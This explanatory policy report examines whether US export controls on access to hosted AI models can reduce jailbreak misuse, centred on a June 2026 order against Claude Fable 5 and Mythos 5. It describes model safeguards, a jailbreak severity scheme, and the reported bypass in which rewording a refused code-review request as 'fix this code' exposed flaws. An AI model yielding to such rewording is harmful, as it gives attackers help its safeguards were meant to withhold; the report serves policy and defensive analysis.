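# Can export controls on access to AI models reduce misuse from jailbreaks?

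## What jailbreaks, hosted models and export controls are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the developer wants it to refuse. An export control is a legal restriction on passing goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries or, in some cases, to foreign nationals within the country. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from the company's new model, Claude Fable 5, and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a jailbreak of Fable 5. Whether such a measure can reduce misuse depends a good deal on how companies run and guard these models, and on what export law is meant to prevent.

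### Hosted models and model weights

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with these billions of numbers and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others sell access to a hosted model, such as Fable 5, and keep the weights on their own servers. Users send prompts to the server over the internet, and the server runs the model and returns the answers.

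Someone who has a model's weights can run the model offline, copy it, and retrain it until it stops refusing, and nobody can take it back. Users of a hosted model keep only the answers they have received. The provider handles every prompt, can filter both prompts and answers, can change those filters overnight for all users, and can close accounts. The weakness of hosting is that a great many people have access at once, and the provider often knows little more about them than an email address and a payment card.

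### How a provider guards a hosted model

Providers combine several safeguards because no single one is reliable. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Providers also run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation and block those they classify as dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

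The hard part is deciding where a classifier should draw its line, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until the company can limit access to known good actors |
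| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk requests, a practice it calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a dangerous request that looks slightly safer than it is will still be blocked. The margin also blocks some requests from honest programmers.

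According to Anthropic, legitimate and criminal high-risk requests differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can't determine this from the text alone, so providers also control who can use each version of a model. For example, Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. This kind of scheme is called trusted access. A nationality rule also controls who can use a model, without changing the model or its classifiers.

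Finally, the provider can review past use for patterns of abuse and ban the accounts responsible. This is slower, but it can catch conduct that shows up only across many conversations. Providers also try to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards covers a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and a rapid-response process for new ones.

### What a jailbreak does to each layer

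Imagine a newspaper that runs a crossword helper on a hosted model. The helper may give hints but never solutions. The newspaper has trained it to decline requests for solutions, and a classifier blocks any question or reply that seems to involve a solution. Because a solution is easy to pass off as a hint, the classifier also blocks most requests for synonyms, nearly all of which are innocent. Every Friday an editor reads the logs and closes the accounts of users who cheat.

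A reader now finds an odd phrasing that works. To work, it had to get the model to answer where its training should have made it decline, and get both the question and the reply past the classifier. The phrasing doesn't affect the editor, so the reader may well lose the account on Friday. But the reader keeps the solutions, can open another account, and can send the phrasing to a friend.

How bad this is depends on what the phrasing unlocks. If it yields only synonyms, it has got only into the safety margin, and Anthropic would call it a minor jailbreak. If it yields the solutions to anagram clues and nothing else, it is a narrow jailbreak with a harmful result. If it yields the solution to any clue in any puzzle, it is a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Minor jailbreaks are usually narrow as well, but they are called minor because their output is harmless.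 Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically of low to moderate severity, since the narrowness limits the attacker, and universal ones as the most concerning. Real attacks tend to need several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them.

In a draft severity scale from 0 to 4, Anthropic scores a jailbreak's breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and how easily someone could find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a zero overall, whatever its other scores. The company's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else would have been dangerous, but finding it today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner already detects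 it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this way of counting, since jailbreaks of its models score lower the more its rivals' models can do. But the reasoning seems right about harm. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, blocking the jailbreak will prevent little harm.

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, estimates what an attacker would need to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, and that Grok's weakest domain cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. One may still exist at a higher price, and $14,000 is not much money for a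 criminal gang, let alone an intelligence service. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

### What an export control is

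The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on exporting items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which here means certain technical information.

Exporters need a licence, meaning permission from BIS, for only a relatively small percentage of the exports covered by the EAR, according to BIS's *Part 730*, the introductory part of the regulations. Whether they need one can depend on the item, the destination country, the user and the intended use. For example, since 19 November 2026 companies have needed a licence to supply advanced computing chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to firms with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison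 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop customers from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule governs the remote use of chips and applies according to where a company is based, not an individual's nationality.

BIS normally makes such rules in public. It can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public rulemaking.

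The legal meaning of "export" is wider than the everyday one. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), it includes both sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The second kind is called a deemed export. Under BIS's *Part 734*, a release includes letting the person inspect something that reveals the technology, or telling them about it in speech or writing. For example, if an engineer in California who is an Indian citizen on a work visa looks over a colleague's controlled chip designs, in law the colleague has exported the designs to India.

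The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. People can take what they learn back to their home country, and their nationality is a rough guide to which country that is.

Whether someone is a foreign person is quite a rough guide to what they know or intend. BIS defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Foreign governments, and companies not organised under US law, also count. If the engineer gets a green card next year, the same conversation stops being an export, although the engineer's knowledge and intentions are unchanged. For people with ties to several foreign countries, the most recent citizenship or permanent residency generally decides, so someone born in Iran who later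 became a Canadian citizen would usually be treated as Canadian. Where the answer is unclear, exporters can ask BIS, whose officials weigh the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed exports* guidance. An employer can manage that for one engineer, but it is hard to picture anyone doing it for millions of accounts.

Model weights fit this scheme fairly well because someone can take them elsewhere. But Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would restrict the developer's own foreign employees and not ordinary users of a hosted model, who never receive the weights. It is unsettled whether sending prompts to a hosted model counts as an export.

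### What a nationality rule would have to do

In the crossword example, a friend who receives the odd phrasing can use it to get solutions in Leeds or Lagos. If the government ordered the newspaper to shut out everyone without a British passport, the phrasing would still work for British readers who know it and foreigners who can borrow a British reader's account. If the newspaper repaired the classifier instead, the phrasing would stop working for everyone.

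A jailbreak is a flaw in a model's safeguards that anyone who knows it can exploit, while a nationality rule changes only who may use the model. The question is how much more of the harm from a jailbreak a government could prevent by barring foreign persons from the hosted model than by leaving access open while the developer repairs the flaw.

Whether export controls reduce misuse from jailbreaks is a separate question from whether switching the model off would. In June 2026 Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. A total shutdown stops every jailbreak of the model concerned, whether or not the order mentions nationality.

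For the nationality rule itself to reduce harm, five links all have to hold:

1. **Coverage.** The people likely to misuse the jailbreak are foreign persons. The rule does nothing about a citizen or a green-card holder.
2. **Enforcement.** The provider can tell which of its users are foreign persons, and can do so before it answers them.
3. **Evasion.** The people it shuts out don't get back in with a borrowed account, a false identity or a helper who has the right papers.
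4. **Substitution.** They can't get the same help from another model or tool. Export law already recognises this problem in general terms: the EAR contain a procedure for judging whether a controlled item is available abroad, and BIS itself notes that many controls work better when other countries maintain them too.
5. **Timing.** The rule takes effect before the misusers have what they need, and before a repair would have stopped them anyway.

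The links multiply. Let *c* be the share of the expected harm that comes from foreign persons, *e* the share of that harm which comes from people the provider can identify and block, *v* the share of what remains that comes from people who don't evade the block, *s* the share of that remainder for which no substitute exists, and *t* the share of what is then left that the rule arrives in time to stop. The fraction of harm prevented is

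*c* × *e* × *v* × *s* × *t*.

If each factor is 0.7, an invented value, the product is about 0.17, so the rule prevents roughly a sixth of the harm. The product can also never exceed its smallest factor. If foreign persons account for 40% of the expected harm, the rule can prevent at most 40% of it, however good the identity checks are.

These are shares of harm, not of people, and the two could differ a lot. A bored teenager who gives up at the first identity check probably adds more to the share of misusers prevented than to the share of harm prevented. A well-funded hacking group might account for most of the harm, and it is also the kind of user best able to borrow an identity or switch to another model.

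## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government and Anthropic were already on bad terms when the company released Fable 5. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which kept defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the declaration in court.

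There was also friction over who could use Mythos, the line of models behind Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that in April Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 US technology and finance firms, so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, then added about 40 more US software companies. The administration later approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. But the dispute had already damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out,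 according to the Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private testers had helped the company attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. It is less clear whether the government agreed to the release. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had approved it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), another source close to the company says only that Anthropic gave notice several times and nobody objected.

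### What the Amazon researchers did

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and is one of its largest investors. Neither company appears to have published the researchers' report. Anthropic showed it privately to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who has given the most detailed description. Moussouris created early bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

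In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. Then they asked the models to "fix this code", which worked. The researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

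A request to fix code could help an attacker because anyone who compares the corrected code with the original can see where the flaw was. The test scripts can also help. Suppose a program crashes whenever a user enters a name longer than 256 characters. The patch makes the program reject long names, and the test enters a long name to check that it does. Anyone who runs the same test against an unpatched copy will crash it. Crashing a program is still far from taking control of it, and most of the work of a serious attack would remain.

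Anthropic's two public accounts differ slightly from each other and from Moussouris's. On 12 June the company wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may well be one of Moussouris's test scripts, described differently, though neither account is clear on this. The difference matters because Anthropic puts writing exploits in its high-risk group. The company nevertheless treats the whole finding as routine defensive work that fell within its safety margin. Its description of the flaws as "previously known" also fits only some of the material Moussouris describes, since the planted flaws were in new code.

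Moussouris goes further than Anthropic and denies that the researchers bypassed a safeguard. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and on this view a model that wouldn't help with that would be worse for defence without being safer. That is a good argument against blocking such requests. But Fable 5 had refused to review the code for flaws, then revealed them when the request was reworded. This looks like a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, though a minor one, whether or not the refusal made sense.

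### From Amazon to the Commerce Department

Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found, according to Herrera and Nolan. The government heard about it through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-powered attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that the cyber capabilities of other companies' models were also a worry.

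Other reports don't quite fit this account. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects much of the conflicting coverage in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, says the Financial Times reported that Jassy had discussed only broader concerns about AI. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It is therefore uncertain whether officials received an unprompted warning or feedback they had asked for, and how much of the technical detail reached the people who made the decision.

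On Friday morning Bessent met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other senior officials to discuss the model. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull it. According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes on a 1 p.m. call to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. In the calls that followed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Bessent told Amodei that this was a bad decision. Both models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out.

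### The order, the shutdown and the return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. It required the company to get a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The letter expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Lawyers dispute whether export law extends this far.

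Anthropic could not immediately sort its users by nationality, so it cut off access for all of them. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By then, more than 80 security executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The talks had ended without a result by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. In press accounts they cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build. By Thursday, Politico reported work on a deal that included a joint framework for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

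Commerce first eased the order on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the new letter, in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of named entities, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline for everyone.

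Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick attached conditions. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell it about any malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after eighteen days offline, having been available for a little over three days before the shutdown. Some US organisations had also regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

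### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's version in a post on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports him as saying that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei refused either to fix the flaw or to pull the model. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein) and described the order as a reluctant last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. A source familiar with the government's thinking made the same complaint to Axios, saying "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix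 the problem or pause access.

The charge that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model seems well founded. The company left it running past the deadline and did not deny in either of its public statements that officials had asked. The charge that it refused to fix the flaw is harder to assess. The repair that eventually satisfied the government was not ready until the end of June, so on the afternoon of 12 June Anthropic could obey an order to fix or withdraw the model only by withdrawing it. But it could have paused Fable 5 while it worked on a repair. Its complaint about a lack of details is also weaker than it sounds, because Amazon had already told it about the finding. Mowshowitz thinks the government's technical case was nonsense, but he still believes that Anthropic should have taken the model down first and argued afterwards.

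Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no special advantage. The company later reported that weaker models could do the same things, and Moussouris, who read the report, agrees that the jailbreak was no reason for an export control. Almost all the public evidence supports this view, but almost all of it comes through Anthropic, which ran the comparisons and chose to show Moussouris the report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, is a partial exception. It examined the safeguards from before and after the repair, and by Anthropic's account its researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published a technical case.

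Amazon's test used simple flaws, so its results are weak evidence of what the same jailbreak could have extracted from Fable 5 on a hard target. This is a better argument for the government's side than any its officials made in public. Mowshowitz considers it and proposes an experiment to settle the question. One person would use Fable 5 and the reworded request to attack real, unpatched software in which Mythos found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not find. That person would not know where the flaw was, and others would try with the two weaker models. If the person with Fable 5 did better, the jailbreak was dangerous. The published accounts don't describe any experiment like this. Anthropic's comparisons show only whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, which is easier to establish. The jailbreak was probably minor, but the evidence for that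 is weaker than Anthropic's confidence suggests.

The two sides may also have been arguing about different things. In the letter, which Freifeld saw, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models or obtain them through someone else. He did not give Anthropic specifics, and the company had to infer that the reason was a jailbreak. If the jailbreak was the only reason, it is odd that the order also covered Mythos 5, whose trusted users already had fewer safeguards to get round. An official told Axios that the government saw no such threat in other companies' models because none had reached the level of Mythos. That statement and the earlier quarrel over the Glasswing list also suggest a concern with the underlying model. The jailbreak was probably the trigger for the order but not the only motive. A defender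 of the order could then say that it had a purpose beyond stopping one jailbreak, but this would also make it weaker evidence about the effect of export controls on jailbreaks.

Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. According to Mowshowitz's summary, The Verge later traced the story to confusion with a brief, separate incident some weeks earlier. No public evidence shows that anyone used the jailbreak to do harm.

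Little more has come out since the summer. The text of the June letter is public, but Amazon's report is apparently still private, as is whatever evidence led officials to see a cyber weapon in it. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic mentioned the episode and warned investors that the government might take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The reported passages add nothing about the jailbreak. The standard officials would apply to the next case is not public either. In early August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to release it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

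### Why the episode does not test a nationality rule

The events of June 2026 can't show whether barring foreigners from a model reduces misuse. The government imposed a nationality rule, but it never operated as one, because Americans had no more access to Fable 5 than anyone else from the evening of 12 June until 1 July. Testing the rule's effect would require a period in which foreigners were shut out, citizens still had access and the jailbreak still worked, and there was no such period.

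In the partial reopening of Mythos 5 on 26 June, Lutnick sorted users by employer rather than nationality. Foreign employees of a listed organisation got access along with their American colleagues, while Americans at unlisted companies did not. Officials had two weeks to design a restriction they could accept, and they chose a form of trusted access that no longer used nationality as the test.

The Wall Street Journal obtained official confirmation that the order was meant to force a complete takedown, according to Mowshowitz. If so, officials may never have wanted to sort users by nationality. They would have chosen the ban on foreign nationals as a legal route to a shutdown because the Commerce Department had powers over exports and could use them the same day.

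The return of the models is no more informative about whether the controls reduced misuse, because by then Commerce had lifted the controls and Anthropic had installed the new classifier. The classifier would be an obvious explanation if misuse was lower in July than in the three days after the launch, while higher misuse might only mean that more people had discovered the model.

Anthropic's account of 30 June gives no count of misuse before, during or after the shutdown, and no later disclosure seems to provide one. Even a full count for Fable 5 would reveal little about the shutdown period, when misuse of that model was zero because nobody could use it. Measuring the shutdown's effect would require tracking how much harm would-be misusers went on to do by other means, including with Opus 4.8 and rival companies' models, which were still available to them. Some of those attacks might come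 to light only months later.

The episode provides almost no evidence about three of the five links. Because citizens lost access too, it can't show what share of the harm came from foreigners. It also provides no evidence about evasion, since Americans' accounts didn't work either and nobody had a reason to borrow one. And without data on where misusers went, it can't show how many found a substitute, although Anthropic's comparisons suggest that one was easy to find for this particular technique.

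When the order came, Anthropic, a leading provider, could not separate foreign users from American ones within a few hours. This was a real enforcement failure, but a limited one, because Lutnick gave Anthropic no time to build a system of checks. A rule announced six months ahead might work better. The order did end access quickly, about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent and more than two weeks before the repair was ready. If the jailbreak had been dangerous, those two weeks could have mattered a great deal. But access ended quickly because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. If it had needed to check each user's documents first, it would have had to choose between keeping the model offline until the checks were done and leaving foreigners with access in the meantime.

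Anthropic could still provide a little of the missing evidence. It required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, so in June it should have been able to search the first three days of traffic for the reworded request. Counting the accounts that tried it, and how many of those went on to do anything harmful, would show whether there was any misuse from this jailbreak for the order to prevent, though it would not test a nationality rule.

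## How the law treats access to a model as an export

The June order was based on the idea that Anthropic exports Fable 5 whenever it lets a foreign person use the model. If that idea is wrong, a company could ask a court to strike down the next such order. If only a narrower version is right, a control would cover far fewer people than the order did, and perhaps none of those who use jailbreaks.

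### From an item to a licence requirement

The EAR can require a licence only for an item that the regulations cover, meaning a physical good, software or technology. Someone also has to export the item, reexport it from one foreign country to another, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person, and some rule has to require a licence for that transaction. The rule is usually public. BIS lists sensitive items under Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), and exporters look up the number and the destination to see whether they need a licence.

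BIS can impose a licence requirement through an is-informed letter instead of a public rule. It can do this for any item subject to the EAR, even one without its own entry on the list. But the requirement applies only if there is an item and an export of it.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. A chip is clearly an item and shipping it to Shanghai is clearly an export, so those letters left little to dispute on either point.

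According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the licence requirement in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered sending or taking the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it. These terms suit a file that someone can carry off. It is much less clear that anyone has sent a model anywhere when a person in Toronto types a question into a web page and a server in Virginia replies. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), considers it novel both that Commerce treated an AI model as a controlled item and that it treated access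 to the model as an export.

### The two grounds in Lutnick's letter

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the statute behind the EAR), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use an item for military intelligence, or divert it to a military-intelligence service, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

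The military-intelligence ground is a poor fit for an order this broad. The licence requirement covered a dentist in Toronto using Fable 5 to tidy up appointment software as well as a Russian intelligence officer. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the citation of this ground odd and notes that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

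The best defence of the mismatch is probably that diversion would make a ban limited to the listed countries easy to get round. A Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to register for Fable 5 with a Beijing address and could easily use an account opened in Canada or Singapore. This is a fair argument for going beyond the list, but an account opened in Ohio would serve the officer just as well, and an American's own use of the model in Ohio isn't an export. The distinction between foreign persons and everyone else matches the limits of Commerce's powers more closely than it matches the risk.

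The emerging-technology ground has no list of countries, so it could support a worldwide control more easily. The procedural difficulty is that the statute provides for these controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed Commerce to skip it. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

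Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters, unlike ordinary licensing, don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That explanation works for § 744.22(b), which is a power to send letters. It is less convincing for § 4817, where the members asked how a technology comes to count as "emerging".

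Commerce had a quick procedure that covered only a few countries, and a worldwide power that required a slower procedure. Government lawyers would presumably argue that each makes up for what the other lacks. No court has ruled on that argument, and one might well reject it.

### If the export is the weights

Model weights are the easiest part of an AI system to treat as an item, and BIS has done so before. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule set worldwide rules for advanced chips and added the weights of certain advanced models to the control list under ECCN 4E091. The control applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers don't release the weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. By June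 2026 the only control written specifically for weights had therefore gone unenforced for a year, and Lutnick didn't rely on it.

According to both the Harvard Law Review essay and Rozenshtein, controls on weights have a fairly firm legal basis. If Anthropic gave a foreign engineer the weights of Fable 5, that would probably be a release of technology in the ordinary sense, since the engineer would then have the working model.

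An export control on model weights has almost nothing to do with jailbreaks. Anyone who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, and users of a hosted model never get the weights. The control would mainly restrict Anthropic's own foreign staff, who Rozenshtein points out could include some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worries the government.

### If the export is the running model

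To stop foreign customers from using Fable 5, Commerce had to control the running model, which is hard to classify as "technology". The statute defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item, and the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". A chip design qualifies because a manufacturer needs it to make the chip. Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before AI models like these existed.

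Even if a court accepted that the model is technology, the government would still have to show that Anthropic releases it by letting someone use it. Suppose the colleague's controlled chip designs stay on a server, and the Indian engineer in California types in a voltage and gets back a predicted temperature. The engineer has used the designs without seeing them. Under BIS's past approach, this would probably not be a release unless the answers revealed controlled details of the designs.

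The main evidence for that approach is a series of advisory opinions on cloud computing, which the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It also said in multiple opinions that a company doesn't export software by hosting it on an American server and letting foreigners use it remotely, provided they can't download the software and don't receive any code, software licence key or controlled technology.

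Mayer Brown identifies three relevant BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies across the industry have relied on them, and they were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote about them at the end of June.

An ordinary user of Fable 5 closely fits the description of a remote software user. The opinions don't protect a provider that sends its users code, but in context this presumably means the code of the hosted program, which Fable 5's users don't get. If it also meant code in answers, which Fable 5 often produces, every online programming tool would fall outside the opinions. The condition about controlled technology does limit the protection, because an answer could contain such technology.

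BIS also defined "release" narrowly in a 2016 rule. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, a release has to reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item or having "potential access" to it doesn't necessarily do that. Someone who chats with Fable 5 doesn't see its weights, architecture or source code.

The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code. An American company can therefore give a foreign employee in Texas a working copy of a program without making a deemed export, even though an engineer with enough time could use the copy to reconstruct something like the source code. A user of Fable 5 gets less than that employee, because the user doesn't receive a working copy of the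 model.

The government's strongest reply would be that foreigners can copy a model through distillation, so letting them use it amounts to handing it over. Distillation means putting a huge number of questions to a model and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models this way. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by pointing to the object-code exclusion. Object code doesn't count as a release even though someone could reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work, so by the essay's reasoning, model access shouldn't count as one just because distillation is possible.

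This answer works for foreigners inside the United States. It is weaker for those abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code out of the country is an export. The distillation argument has two other problems. Distillation produces new weights that imitate some of what the original model can do, but it doesn't reveal the original weights. It also takes a great many prompts, so the risk of distillation is a reason to restrict bulk users but not a good reason to refuse a Canadian programmer's first prompt.

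Even if a court accepted the distillation argument, it would justify the order by a different harm from the one that seems to have triggered it. A jailbreaker who wants one working exploit may need only a few answers, while a laboratory that wants to copy the model's general ability can get plenty of useful answers without a jailbreak.

The opinions and the 2016 rule aren't final, because BIS can change its interpretation of its own regulations. Courts usually expect an agency that abandons a long-standing position to admit the change and give reasons, however. Commerce has shown no sign of retreating from its June position. The 26 June letter that reopened Mythos 5 to listed organisations, which Axios quotes, said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports to them, "including deemed exports". Lutnick used almost the same words when he withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June,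 according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and he did not concede that access had never been an export.

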